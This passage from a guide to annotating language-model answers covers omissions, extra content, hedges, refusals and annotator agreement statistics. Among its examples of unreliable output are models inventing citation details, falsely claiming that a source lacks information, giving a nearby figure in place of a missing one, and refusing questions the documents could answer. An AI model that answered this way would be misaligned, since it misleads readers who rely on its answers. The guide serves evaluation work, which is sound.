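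An answer that ignores a section or paper may be missing something. This should count as an omission only if the section or paper contains an item on the list, since a good answer to a narrow question will leave most of its source unused. The checklist seems to help people notice ignored papers, but the sample is too small to prove much. Of ten scientists, one noticed an ignored paper unprompted and two reported one when working through the checklist.

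Missing details are the hardest to judge, because almost any answer could include more of them. In one case, the model was asked how a team had characterised the performance of its microphones before using them in the field. It correctly named four measurements: absolute sensitivity, frequency response, total harmonic distortion and noise floor. It left out the frequency and sound pressure level for the sensitivity test, the calibration equipment for the frequency response, and the environment and procedure for the noise-floor test, all of which were in the source.

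The experts found the answer misleading because the results of such measurements depend on the conditions. A microphone's sensitivity can vary with frequency and sound level, so a reader who knows only that the team measured sensitivity can't repeat the test or compare the result with anyone else's. The four names would have been a complete answer if the question had asked *which* properties the team measured, but it asked *how*, so the answer should have included the conditions too.

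Experts don't always agree on how much detail an answer needs. Some of the scientists wanted full technical detail, while others found the same amount wordy and preferred a summary. The guidelines should therefore specify who the answer is for. An engineer who plans to repeat the test needs the sound pressure level, but a manager who only wants to know whether the microphones were tested does not.

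### Hard cases

Sometimes an answer is right but less specific than the reference. For example, a model might answer "1912" when asked when the *Titanic* sank, while the reference answer is "15 April 1912". A reasonable rule is to require only as much precision as the question asks for, so a year is enough for "in what year" but "on what date" requires the full date. For questions that just ask "when", the guidelines should set a minimum, such as the year.

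The main objection to this rule is that it can reward vagueness, because a model that isn't sure of the date can give only the year. Without a minimum level of detail, it could be even vaguer. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) treated "1524" and "the 16th century" as equivalent when they compared answers by hand in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. Yotkova and colleagues point to another approach, by Yona and others, which uses reference answers at several levels of detail and considers both how accurate and how informative an answer is. This is fairer, but someone has to write the extra reference answers.

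List questions raise a similar problem. Unlike the question about three European cities, many don't make clear how many items a complete answer needs: every member of a group, or only a few examples. The set that Kamalloo and colleagues used included "who dies in the lost city of z", about a film, and an annotator could accept one character or require every character who dies. Their two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, and list questions were one of the three main sources of disagreement.

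For unclear cases, the best default is to require the whole list if it is short and well defined, and otherwise to set a minimum number of items before labelling starts. Any minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and requiring the whole list is strict, since an answer with 49 of the 50 American states gets the same label as one with two. Labellers can preserve that difference with little extra work by recording the number of items present alongside the label.

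A reference answer may also contain more than the question requires. One LiveRAG question was whether barefoot activity outdoors is linked to reduced inflammation. The reference answer is yes, but it also includes a recommendation of 15 to 20 minutes a day and claims of benefits for energy and jet lag. An annotator should take those extras off the list and should not mark a model's answer incomplete for leaving them out.

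This rule can go wrong when the extra material is a warning. Another LiveRAG question was about which solar cycles a study of temperatures in the Qilian Mountains had identified. The reference gives the lengths of the cycles, then adds that the evidence is weak for statistical reasons. The strength of the evidence wasn't part of the question, but a reader who sees only the lengths will probably be too confident that the cycles are real. Qualifications like this should stay on the list if omitting them would mislead readers, though annotators will sometimes disagree about which omissions are misleading.

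Finally, the reference itself may be incomplete. Kamalloo and colleagues cite a question about Beijing's former name, where the benchmark's list of answers included "Peking" but not "Jicheng", an older name that is also correct. Their annotators could use a search engine, and the team added the answers the annotators accepted to the list. That is a good rule, provided someone then rechecks any earlier answers marked wrong under the old list. A reference can also lack something the question requires. If the reference for the air question gave only the names of the gases, "Nitrogen and oxygen" would match it and still be incomplete.

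Searching takes time, and two annotators may find sources that disagree. A list that grows in this way also favours the systems whose answers the annotators have already seen. A program that compares answers with the list will still fail a newer model for a correct answer that isn't on it.

### What the annotator needs at hand

An omission is often harder to notice than a false statement, which a suspicious reader can look up, because there may be no sign that anything is missing. For example, nothing in the question about microphones indicates that the answer should include a sound pressure level. One of the scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely would not know that an answer had ignored an important part of it.

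An answer can even state wrongly that the missing information isn't in the source. When the system was asked what type of microphone architecture a team had developed, its answer was that the context did not explicitly state it, although the whole purpose of the paper was to explain that architecture. Someone without the paper would have no reason to doubt this answer and might credit the model with honesty.

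The annotator therefore needs the whole source as well as the reference answer. In another case, the system claimed that a paper gave no specific numerical results, when they were in a table on page 8. For questions with no fixed source, the annotator has to use a search engine instead. The annotator also needs the list of required items, a description of the intended reader, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise what matters.

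If experts are scarce, one of them can write the checklist and less specialised annotators can apply it. TREC instead has the assessor who writes a question's nuggets also judge the answers, which keeps the interpretation of each nugget consistent. If the work is divided, the expert should add a note to each item on what would count as a match, since "transported captives to coastal slave forts" evidently needed one. The checklist should also be short, because the scientists found their 34-question one tiring to use.

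## Deciding whether extra content is harmless, distracting or false, and when an answer is wrong

The list of required items also shows an annotator what is extra: anything left in the generated answer once each item on the list has found its match. Some of it may be useful, some may waste the reader's time, and some may be false. An annotator can sort it out by answering five questions in order:

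1. Is the core answer, the part that responds to the question, right?
2. Does the generated answer contain anything beyond that?
3. Is the extra content true?
4. Is it relevant to the question?
5. Would it change what a reader concludes?

Three of the answers about dry air come out like this:

| | Answer 3 (adds argon) | Answer 4 (adds methane) | Answer 5 (swaps the shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core right? | Yes | Yes | No |
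| Extra content? | Argon, about 1% | Methane, about 1% | None |
| True? | Yes | No | – |
| Relevant? | Yes | Yes | – |
| Effect on the reader | Learns one more fact | Gets a false idea of methane | – |
| Label | Correct, with a true addition | Correct on the question, with a false addition | Wrong |

Checking the core first keeps annotators from counting the same error twice. Both claims in answer 5 respond directly to the question, so they make the answer wrong and don't also count as false additions. Annotators check truth before relevance because they might otherwise dismiss a sentence as padding and never check whether it is true. An annotator who gives each answer a single label can stop once the core turns out to be wrong, but one who marks each fault separately should check the rest of the answer.

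### Four kinds of addition

The third and fourth questions separate four kinds of extra content:

- *true elaboration*, which is true and helps with the question;
- *superfluous content*, which is true but doesn't help;
- *unsupported content*, for which the annotator finds no good evidence either way;
- *false content*, which the evidence contradicts.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, applied similar labels to single claims. They took 85 questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, collected 170 answers from eleven language models, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. One question was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. The claim that the call is free would be "main", because it answers the question. The claim that treatment at the hospital may cost money would be supplementary, and the claim that Japanese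 fire engines are red would be irrelevant. Annotators also decided whether web sources supported each claim, refuted it or left it open:

| | Main | Supplementary | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 625 | 54 |
| Refuted | 70 | 172 | 8 |
| Not enough information | 140 | 345 | 74 |

The other 175 claims were opinions and other statements that nobody could check.

Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly. Of the 250 false claims, 180 were outside the direct answer, so an evaluator who checked only the direct answer would have missed 72% of them. Among the claims that annotators could settle, about 22% were false in each group, so nothing here suggests that supplementary claims are more accurate than direct answers. These error rates are probably higher than they would be elsewhere, because the models are old and the questions come from misinformation.

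The remark about hospital fees is a good example of true elaboration. It goes beyond the question, but a caller who knows only that the ambulance is free might not expect a hospital bill.

Superfluous content is harder to define. One scientist who tested the schema by Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked for a paper's main technical proposition, and the answer also included its justification and impact. Eight of the ten scientists noticed superfluous content before they saw the checklist, so people seem to find it easily. A practical test is whether the reader would lose anything worth having if the passage were deleted. Superfluous content is harmless if the reader can skip it and distracting if it makes the core answer hard to find. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also describe answers in which tangential background obscured an error.

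Unsupported content needs its own label because a claim without evidence may still be true. Of the 1,913 claims, 559 got the label "not enough information", although annotators had at least one page to read for all but two claims in the whole set. Yotkova and colleagues combine unsupported and false additions. Combining the 559 claims with the refuted ones in the same way would have raised the number of "false" claims from 250 to 809. The label can also mean only that one annotator's search failed, so Niwa and colleagues let a judgement with evidence override another annotator's "not enough information".

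### Checking whether an addition is true

A reference answer contains only what the question asks for, so graders can seldom use it to check anything else in a response. One question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, asks who was governor of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949. The reference answer is Sri Prakasa. A model gave that name but added that he served until 27 May 1950, a year after the end date in the question. Either the model or the question has the year wrong, and a grader can't tell which from the reference answer.

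In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found this example by having a model grade each answer ten times and then reading the answers whose grades varied most. The recurring patterns included correct answers that added information or corrected an assumption in the question.

Many evaluators have adopted SimpleQA's grading instructions, which have a weakness in how they handle extra content. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) reproduces an example that asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. A response that adds both daughters' dates of birth counts as correct, partly because it doesn't contradict the reference answer. But the reference answer contains only names, so a wrong date of birth wouldn't contradict it either.

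The study by Niwa and colleagues shows how much work a thorough check takes. For each claim, annotators had up to ten web pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. They judged the claim as of a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, and recorded the passage that determined their judgment. Three annotators judged every claim, at a total cost of about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 for an average answer of 11.3 claims. The team left out PDF files because long documents would have cost too much to read, which may explain some of the unsettled claims.

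Few evaluators can check every addition this way. It takes less work to ask the fifth question before the third and check only the additions that would matter to a reader if they were false. The annotator should then mark the rest "unchecked" rather than "true", because no one has verified them.

Sources are also of little use to someone who doesn't know which claim to doubt. A scientist asked Martin-Boyle and colleagues' system about "BVI noise", which in helicopter rotor research means noise from blade vortex interaction. The system expanded the acronym as "Boundary Value Problem" and gave a coherent explanation of the wrong thing. A specialist would notice this at once, but most other people would have no reason to look it up.

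### Should "misleading" be a label?

The fifth question is about the effect on a reader, and the answer doesn't work well as an error label. Martin-Boyle and colleagues dropped "misleading" from their schema, and their early notes show why. The experts had used "misleading due to minor omission" and "misleading due to ignoring large sections of paper", which both describe incomplete answers, and "misleading in important way", which doesn't identify an error. A developer who learns that 30 answers were misleading doesn't know whether to look for false statements or missing ones. Annotators who use the label also have to imagine a reader, and two annotators may imagine different people.

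Categories based only on errors can make some bad answers look fine. *MARO* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, gives an example. When the reports didn't contain the requested figure, one system usually noted that the evidence was missing and then supplied a nearby figure, such as the value for another year. Each statement in such an answer can be true, yet the answer may misinform a policy reader as much as a made-up number would.

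Instructions to annotators therefore often mention the effect on a reader. Yotkova and colleagues cite criteria by Bulian and others that accept an answer if it has all the required content and no misleading additions. To apply that rule, an annotator has to consider what a reader would conclude from the additions.

The best solution is to treat "misleading" as a question about each fault rather than as a category. The annotator first names the fault, such as a false addition or an omission, and then records whether it would mislead the intended reader about something that matters. This second mark measures how serious the fault is. If an answer seems misleading but the annotator can't name a fault, the cause is often a missing qualification. For instance, an answer that gives the figure for another year needs to state clearly that this figure may differ from the one the reader wanted.

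### Kinds of wrong answer

Some answers are entirely wrong. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, six of the ten scientists noticed at least one such answer before they saw the checklist, and eight noticed answers that were right in outline but wrong in their details. One answer about test results gave the differences as under 2% in one comparison and as large as 16% in another, while the paper's figures ranged from 1% to 14%.

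A wrong detail makes the whole answer wrong if the question asked for that detail. This question asked for the numbers, so they were the core answer. If it had asked about the purpose of the tests, the same numbers would have been a false addition.

An answer can also sound convincing but get the central point wrong. When one expert asked what a diffractive optic is, the system described an optical element that modifies light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. This is partly right, since a diffractive optic is an optical element that modifies light, but it does so by diffraction, which the system didn't list. Because the question asks for a definition, getting the mechanism wrong makes the core answer wrong.

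A self-contradictory answer makes a claim and later reverses it, or gives two values that can't both be right. Annotators should normally count it as wrong even if one version matches the reference answer, because the reader can't tell which to believe. If the answer openly corrects itself, it seems fair to judge the corrected version.

Annotators should check whether a question's premise is true before they judge an answer that rejects it. Yotkova and colleagues put such answers in their lowest class, "contradictory", which makes sense only if the premise is true. About 12% of the questions that Yang and colleagues wrote for CRAG have a deliberately false premise. One asks for the name of the rap album that Taylor Swift made before she moved to pop. She had made no such album, so the right response is to reject the premise.

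Finally, an answer can be true but respond to a different question. The expert on diffractive optics also asked how to make them, and the system described their properties and uses. The expert's only objection was that none of the answer was about making them. Another expert asked for the results of an experiment and got an accurate account of the design goals.

These answers are hard to label because they contain no false statement but leave out everything the question requires. TREC and CRAG both count them as wrong, which is better than calling them incomplete. A reader who asked for results and got design goals might well mistake the goals for results, and even a reader who notices the switch has learned nothing about the question. Annotators should note that the content was true, so that nobody later counts these answers as made-up facts.

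People often overlook this fault. Only one of the ten scientists noticed it unprompted, and two reported it when they worked through the checklist. Rereading the question after the answer is a quick precaution. But if the question has two reasonable readings, the annotator should accept an answer to either. For example, a system was asked how interview findings complemented or contradicted survey findings, and it explained how the interviews added context without comparing the two point by point. Martin-Boyle and colleagues accepted this answer because it fit one reasonable reading of the question.

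### When a false addition makes the whole answer wrong

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces SimpleQA's instructions, which count "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as an incorrect answer to the question about Obama's children because it adds a false name to the two right ones. By the same standard, a grader could reject the methane answer, even though it includes both right gases.

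One workable rule is that a false addition makes the whole answer wrong if a reader who believed every word would then answer the original question wrongly. After reading "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", the reader would name three children and be wrong. After reading the methane answer, the reader would still say correctly that nitrogen and oxygen make up most of dry air, at about 78% and 21%, so the false claim about methane doesn't make the whole answer wrong.

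The rule doesn't match every published scheme. If a model is asked to name three cities in Europe and gives Paris, Rome, Madrid and Tokyo, a reader who believed it might choose Tokyo as one of the three, so the answer would be wrong under the rule. Yotkova and colleagues would call it a correct answer with an invalid addition. Either choice is defensible, but the guidelines need to specify one.

A more serious objection is that a false addition can be dangerous even when the question is answered correctly. A model might give the right dose of a medicine and add, falsely, that it is safe to take with alcohol. The label "correct on the question, with a false addition" is accurate here, but it makes the answer sound much better than it is. Such cases need the separate mark for misleading faults, and an evaluator may want to give any answer with a dangerous addition the same score as a wrong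 one.

### Hedges and refusals

A hedge expresses doubt about an answer, while a refusal gives no answer. For the air question, reasonable labels would be:

| Generated answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Probably nitrogen, about 78%, and oxygen, about 21%, but I'm not certain | Correct |
| Possibly oxygen, about 78%, and nitrogen, about 21% | Wrong |
| Nitrogen and either oxygen or argon, but I can't tell which | Not attempted |
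| I don't know | Not attempted |
| Nobody has ever measured the shares | Wrong |

The first two labels follow SimpleQA's rules. A hedged answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing false. Under the version of the rules in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a false statement is incorrect even if it comes with a phrase such as "I think". Some evaluators will also want the distinction made in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), whose annotators labelled a false claim a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, but an error if the model expressed uncertainty. Both are wrong answers, but the expressed uncertainty gives the reader some warning.

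Answers that list several candidates are harder to label. In the test by Haas and colleagues, the model judge was often inconsistent about whether a hedge counted as an attempt. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts even a random guess as an attempt, and accepts any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the correct one. A grader could take "covers" to include a list of five names with the right one among them, which would reward the answer stuffing that TREC banned. It is better to give credit only if the model commits to one candidate. If the model clearly prefers one, the annotator should judge that one. Otherwise, "not attempted" is a fair label unless every candidate is wrong. In that case the answer is wrong, since whichever one the reader picks will be false.

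Vague numbers raise the same problem. In one example from the rules that *Too Consistent to Detect* reproduces, the reference figure is about 120,000. The rules classify "113k" as incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" as not attempted, because they neither confirm nor contradict the figure. This is reasonable for "more than 50k". It is harder to see why the rules should treat "around 100k" more leniently than "113k", which is closer to the reference figure.

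Refusals should have their own label, as they do in CRAG. Several scientists in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues preferred an honest "I don't know" to an unreliable attempt, and one praised the system for reporting that it could not read the figures in a paper. Such responses frustrated others when they expected a definite answer. A separate label lets each evaluator decide how much credit to give a refusal.

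Some answers that look like refusals are false statements. An annotator has no reason to dispute "I don't know", which describes only the model, but "Nobody has ever measured the shares" is a false claim about the world. Automatic graders have trouble telling the two kinds of answer apart. Haas and colleagues give the example of a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is seven, but the model answered that the show never gives an exact number. If the show does give one, the model's answer is wrong.

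Clear examples help graders decide when an answer is wrong. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, found that its automatic grader labelled too many answers "not attempted". Its developers added counter-examples to the grader's instructions to show that false refusals, irrelevant answers and gibberish count as incorrect. On one model's output, the grader's agreement with human experts about which answers were incorrect and which were not attempted rose from 75% to 98%.

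Counting every false refusal as incorrect hides the difference between a model that declined to answer and one that gave a false answer. *MARO* separates the two, using "false refusal" for a response that withholds an answer the documents support. One of its systems refused about a fifth of the questions it could have answered. In two other systems, a guard against unsupported answers turned some misleading hedges into clean refusals but also caused some false refusals. To see whether adding such a guard is worthwhile, annotators have to record whether each refused question had an answer in the documents.

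## Running the annotation and measuring agreement

Rules for labelling answers are only useful if different people apply them in the same way. Annotation projects usually work towards that in five steps:

1. Write a definition of each category, with an example.
2. Try the definitions on a small pilot batch, compare the labels, and revise the wording.
3. Hide which system wrote each answer, and put the answers in random order.
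4. Have two people label each answer without seeing each other's labels.
5. Have a third person settle the disagreements.

The examples work best if they all answer the same question, as the five answers about dry air do, because annotators can then see how the categories differ. The pilot answers shouldn't go into the final set, since the annotators will have discussed them.

Hiding the systems' identities keeps annotators from favouring a system they expect to do well. The reviewers for *MARO* compared two systems' answers on cards that left out the systems' names and the number of sources each had used. The same study has some evidence that background information affects grades, although from a model judge rather than people. The judge graded 100 answers twice, once with a record of the system's own fact-checking and once without it. Five answers got a different mark for correctness, all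 of them better with the record. Blinding is rarely complete, though. One of the two systems had instructions to refuse with a fixed sentence, which a reviewer could soon learn to recognise.

Evaluators should calculate agreement before the third person resolves any disagreements, because the final labels no longer show who disagreed. Ideally, the third person should decide before looking at the two labels, then add the reason to the guidelines so that annotators label similar cases the same way. Some projects take a majority vote instead. That works for accept-or-reject decisions, where three votes always produce a majority, but with five categories, three people can choose three different labels.

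### Four questions about each answer

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, replaced category names with yes-or-no questions. They wanted to know when a system's answer could stand in for the reference answer, and they set two conditions:

- the new answer contains at least the relevant information in the reference answer, and omits none of it;
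- it adds nothing misleading, and no excessive superfluous information.

Annotators judge both conditions in light of the question and the source passage. For example, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which types of teachers are retiring, but not if it asks about schools. The definition is also asymmetric, so an answer that is better than the reference passes. When a question asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, annotators accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", although the reference answer was only "HIV/AIDS".

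Annotators saw the question, a Wikipedia passage and the two answers, and worked through four questions:

| Question about the new answer | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it a completely different answer? | Stop: not acceptable | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Would it tell the person asking at least as much, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added? | Stop: acceptable | Answer questions 3 and 4 |
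| 3. Does it remove important information? | Omission | No omission |
| 4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information? | Harmful addition | No harmful addition |

On the air question, "Nitrogen and oxygen" gets a yes only on question 3, and the methane answer gets a yes only on question 4. An answer with both faults gets a yes on both questions, so both faults are recorded. The argon answer probably passes at question 2.

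The protocol is less suited to wrong answers. The answer that swaps the shares names the right gases, so an annotator may hesitate to call it "completely different". In a similar example from Bulian and colleagues, the question asks what else is typical of Southern California's weather besides sunny days. The reference answer is "infrequent rain", and a system answered "rain". They accurately describe this as dropping important information, but a reader would believe the opposite of the truth. The protocol also rejects some correct answers, such as one that names three European cities other than those in the reference, which would count as completely different. Question 4 groups false additions with superfluous ones. An evaluator who needs those distinctions could ask first whether the response to the question is false, and later whether each addition is true.

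In early trials, annotators saw a much shorter version of question 2, "Can the second answer be used in place of the first answer?", with the exact definition in the general instructions. The details often confused them, and Bulian and colleagues had more success after putting the definition in the question itself. The researchers also avoided the word "equivalent", because annotators might interpret it differently.

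The researchers collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 answer pairs, leaving out answers that matched a reference exactly. When two people rated the same pair, they agreed 92% of the time. *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.84. Annotators accepted about 55% of the pairs, and two people who accepted 55% at random would disagree about half the time. The annotators disagreed 8% of the time, which is about 16% of the chance rate, and alpha is 1 minus this fraction.

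Those results are good, but they have a narrow basis. Only about 2,500 pairs had more than one rating, and the other 15,000 or so had just one. Judging by the arithmetic, both figures seem to be about the final decision to accept or reject. If so, they don't show whether annotators agreed on what was missing or added. The answers were also easy to compare, because they came from older systems, such as BiDAF and XLNet, that copied a short span of text from the passage. These systems could copy the wrong words but couldn't invent a figure for methane. Bulian and colleagues warn that long answers could be harder to judge, so 92% is probably close to the best agreement to expect when people label a chatbot's paragraphs. Their ratings have since been used to train a program that makes the same judgement.

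### Correcting agreement for chance

*Cohen's kappa* is the usual measure for two annotators who each put every answer into one category. If *p* is the share of answers on which they agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

To find *e*, multiply the two annotators' rates of using each label and add up the results. Suppose that two annotators, Ana and Ben, label 100 answers like this:

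| | Ben: correct | Ben: incomplete | Ben: extraneous | Ben: wrong | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: correct | 50 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 56 |
| Ana: incomplete | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Ana: extraneous | 6 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| Ana: wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Ben's total | 56 | 14 | 18 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 10 + 8 + 12 = 80 answers, so *p* is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.56² + 0.14² + 0.18² + 0.12² = 0.38. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.68.

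Merging "incomplete" and "extraneous" into one label, "partially correct", turns the eight answers on which Ana and Ben split between those two labels into agreements, so *p* rises to 0.88. Chance agreement rises to 0.43, and kappa comes to about 0.79. Kappa is higher only because the annotators no longer record whether an answer left something out or added something, which may be what the evaluator wanted to know. Merging "correct" with "extraneous" instead would give an even higher kappa, 0.81, so a high kappa is not in itself a reason to choose one set of categories over another.

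The full table is more useful than the single number. Ana and Ben agree on all 12 wrong answers, but Ben agrees with only 8 of Ana's 18 "extraneous" labels. Twelve of the 20 disagreements are between "correct" and "extraneous", which suggests that the guidelines don't make clear how much extra material an answer may contain before it counts as extraneous. The other eight are between "incomplete" and "extraneous". Those answers may have both faults, in which case marking each fault separately would resolve the disagreements.

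A kappa from 100 answers is also imprecise. The 95% interval here runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.80, so a second batch could easily give a noticeably different figure. Bulian and colleagues cite a custom of requiring an alpha above 0.8, but an evaluator could not tell from either 0.68 or 0.79 whether the labels are good enough for a particular purpose.

Kappa can be low even when annotators agree almost all the time. Suppose a strong model answers 100 questions. Both annotators mark 90 answers correct and 2 wrong, and they disagree on the other 8, with each marking 4 of those correct. They agree on 92% of the answers, but because each uses "correct" 94% of the time, chance agreement is already 89% and kappa is only 0.29. *Gwet's AC1*, a coefficient whose estimate of chance agreement is low when one label dominates, is 0.91 for the same labels. Both values are defensible, as kappa reflects how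 few of the wrong answers the annotators agreed on and AC1 reflects their agreement on nearly everything else. A kappa from one project therefore can't be compared with an AC1 from another.

### Revising the labels after a pilot

Longer answers and more detailed labels make it harder for annotators to agree. In *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025), annotators read answers in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi and decided whether the passages given to the model supported each sentence.

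The first pilot used ten English answers and three annotators. They could label a sentence "supported" or choose one of seven errors: contradiction, hallucination, misreferencing, a shift in nuance, opinion stated as fact, wrong reasoning, or some other mistake. Agreement was very low. The team then cut the list of errors to three, but AC1 was still only 0.45. Having fewer labels was not enough, so after studying the disagreements they made four changes:

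- They used two levels of labels. Annotators first chose "supported", "not supported" or "challenging to determine", and then gave a more detailed reason.
- The "challenging to determine" label meant that annotators no longer had to guess.
- A flow chart made every annotator consider the same points in the same order.
- Numbers replaced the names of the detailed labels, because annotators could misinterpret the names.

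AC1 then rose to 0.81. Some of that increase may come from measuring agreement on the three broad labels only, whereas the earlier list included different kinds of error. As with Ana and Ben, agreement tends to rise when annotators don't have to distinguish one kind of error from another.

The final results support this explanation. Cruz Blandón and colleagues measured agreement on a small part of the main dataset, and again on a larger set in which five people labelled every sentence. These are the ranges of AC1 across the five languages:

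| Judgement | Main set, 3 annotators, 13–31 sentences per language | Larger set, 5 annotators, 208–370 sentences per language |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence supported? | 0.84–0.93 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Detailed reason | 0.18–0.63 | 0.33–0.53 |
| Is the sentence relevant? | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Detailed type of relevance | 0.91–1.00 | 0.79–0.97 |

Annotators usually agreed that a sentence lacked support, but not on what was wrong with it. Cruz Blandón and colleagues attribute the disagreement to ambiguous guidelines, and suspect that some of it is subjective and would remain under any guidelines. When they later tested model judges, they based the main scores on the broad labels and used the detailed ones to see which kinds of error the judges missed. Other evaluators could also base their totals on the broad labels and use the detailed ones as notes to help explain a decision.

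Agreement was much higher for the relevance labels, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to label extraneous content. The pilot had used "must have", "nice to have" and "irrelevant". Cruz Blandón and colleagues replaced these with "directly answers the question", "adds context to the answer" and "unrelated to the question", and agreement rose considerably. The new labels describe what a sentence does, whereas the old ones required annotators to judge how much a reader would want it. People seem to find it fairly easy to separate a direct response from elaboration, and much harder to agree on the type of a false or unsupported statement.

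The table also shows that agreement measured on only a few sentences can be unreliable. For French, AC1 for the broad labels was 0.89 on 23 sentences but 0.72 on 370. The larger set had no "challenging to determine" option. This may have lowered agreement, but probably not by much, since annotators had used that label for at most 3.2% of sentences in any language. Such rare use also makes it less likely that annotators chose the option to avoid hard decisions.

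A language model also highlighted the sentences in each passage that might support the answer. This aid saves reading time but deserves more caution. Every annotator sees the same highlights, so they may agree only because they all overlooked the same unmarked sentence.

### Faults that annotators miss together

Two annotators who both overlook an error will agree perfectly. When ten scientists tested the schema by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, only one noticed invented citation details while commenting freely. With the checklist, which asked whether every author, year, title and identifier was right, eight more reported such errors according to the results table, although the paper's text names only five. Without the checklist, two of these scientists reading the same answers would probably have agreed that the citations were fine.

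The checklist always came after the free comments, so a second reading may explain some of the difference. But a second reading should have turned up more faults of every kind. With the checklist, no additional scientist reported a self-contradiction, though only five had noticed one before, and only two more reported wrong details in an answer that was right in outline. The large increase was in citations, which hardly anyone had thought to check. One scientist had noticed a citation mistake earlier, but only because it was in their own name.

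An annotator who works from a checklist and one who reads freely are therefore doing different tasks, and their labels shouldn't go into the same agreement figure. The checklist is better for counting faults, but free comments are still worth collecting in the pilot because they can reveal faults missing from the list. The ten scientists raised three kinds of invented content that the original schema lacked, including made-up equations.

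Planting a few errors would also be useful, because agreement alone doesn't measure annotators' accuracy. The evaluator can add a false citation to some answers or delete a required item from them, then measure the share of these errors that annotators catch.

### Marking passages instead of whole answers

Annotators can also mark the exact words where a fault occurs. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) built the HaluQuestQA dataset this way in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*. Experts in seven fields, from physics to law, read 698 questions from Reddit, each with one answer by a person and one by GPT-4. They marked about 1,800 spans under five headings: false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant content, incompleteness, and examples or references.

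Experts had to give a written reason for each error they marked. For a factual error, they had to explain why it was wrong, preferably with a source. Text counted as irrelevant if removing it would leave the answer no worse. For incompleteness, they had to supply the missing information, a good safeguard against vague complaints that an answer "lacks detail".

Spans make labels easier to check, because a third person can see which words an annotator objected to. They also help annotators separate several faults in one answer. If an answer omits the shares of nitrogen and oxygen and adds a false claim about methane, the annotator can mark the methane claim and record the missing shares separately.

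But annotators can't mark text that is missing. Sachdeva and colleagues let experts either mark a passage that needed more detail or apply the label to the whole answer. In one of their examples, an answer about why alcohol feels warm in the throat mentions a "barrier" between the stomach and the throat, and the annotator can mark that word and ask what the barrier is. The answer "Nitrogen and oxygen" contains no such word. The choice affects their score, which is 1 minus the share of sentences with errors. Marking one thin sentence in a ten-sentence answer lowers the score by 0.1, whereas labeling the whole answer would presumably lower it far more, although the same fact may be missing in both cases.

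Agreement on spans is also harder to define. One annotator might mark "methane", another "about 1%", and a third the whole phrase, even though all three object to the same claim. The guidelines need a rule for how much two spans must overlap to count as a match. Sachdeva and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. This appears to measure agreement on which answer was better, so their main results don't make clear how well the experts' spans matched.

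Marking spans is also slow. Experts took 15 to 20 minutes per question, compared with about five and a half for the English part of MEMERAG, where annotators labelled whole sentences of much shorter answers. Spans are worth the time if developers will use them to fix particular errors. For comparing two systems' error totals, labels for whole answers or sentences are usually enough.

### How one misread item changed a result

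Reviewers in *MARO* had to answer yes or no to an item about refusals. One reviewer, the only one who rated all 100 questions, took the item to mean "should the system refuse this question?" when it meant "did the answer refuse?". That reviewer also marked correctness as impossible to assess for eight of the ten questions that the documents couldn't answer.

The team clarified the instruction and had the reviewer rate those ten cards again. Before the change, the multi-agent system led a simpler one on correctness by 0.142 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.283. Afterwards the lead was 0.117, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.258. One reviewer's new ratings of ten cards were enough to make the interval include zero, so the study could no longer report a reliable advantage. *MARO* gives both results, which is the right way to handle a correction made after the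 ratings have been collected.

A pilot that included a few unanswerable questions would have had a good chance of catching the misreading. Pilot batches often consist of typical answers, but instructions tend to fail on rare cases. Asking annotators to explain each item in their own words before they start also helps.

Even with blinded cards and written guidelines, pairs of reviewers gave the same mark for correctness only 50.8% of the time. Weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.354. Some reviewers were evidently stricter than others. One gave the multi-agent system an average of 0.82 for correctness and another gave it 1.71, although the second also rated 72 questions that the first did not. These differences had less effect on the comparison between systems because each reviewer rated both systems' answers to the same question, and the study used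 the difference between the two marks. If each reviewer had rated only one system, it would have been hard to tell whether low marks came from a strict reviewer or a bad system.

### When only one person labels each answer

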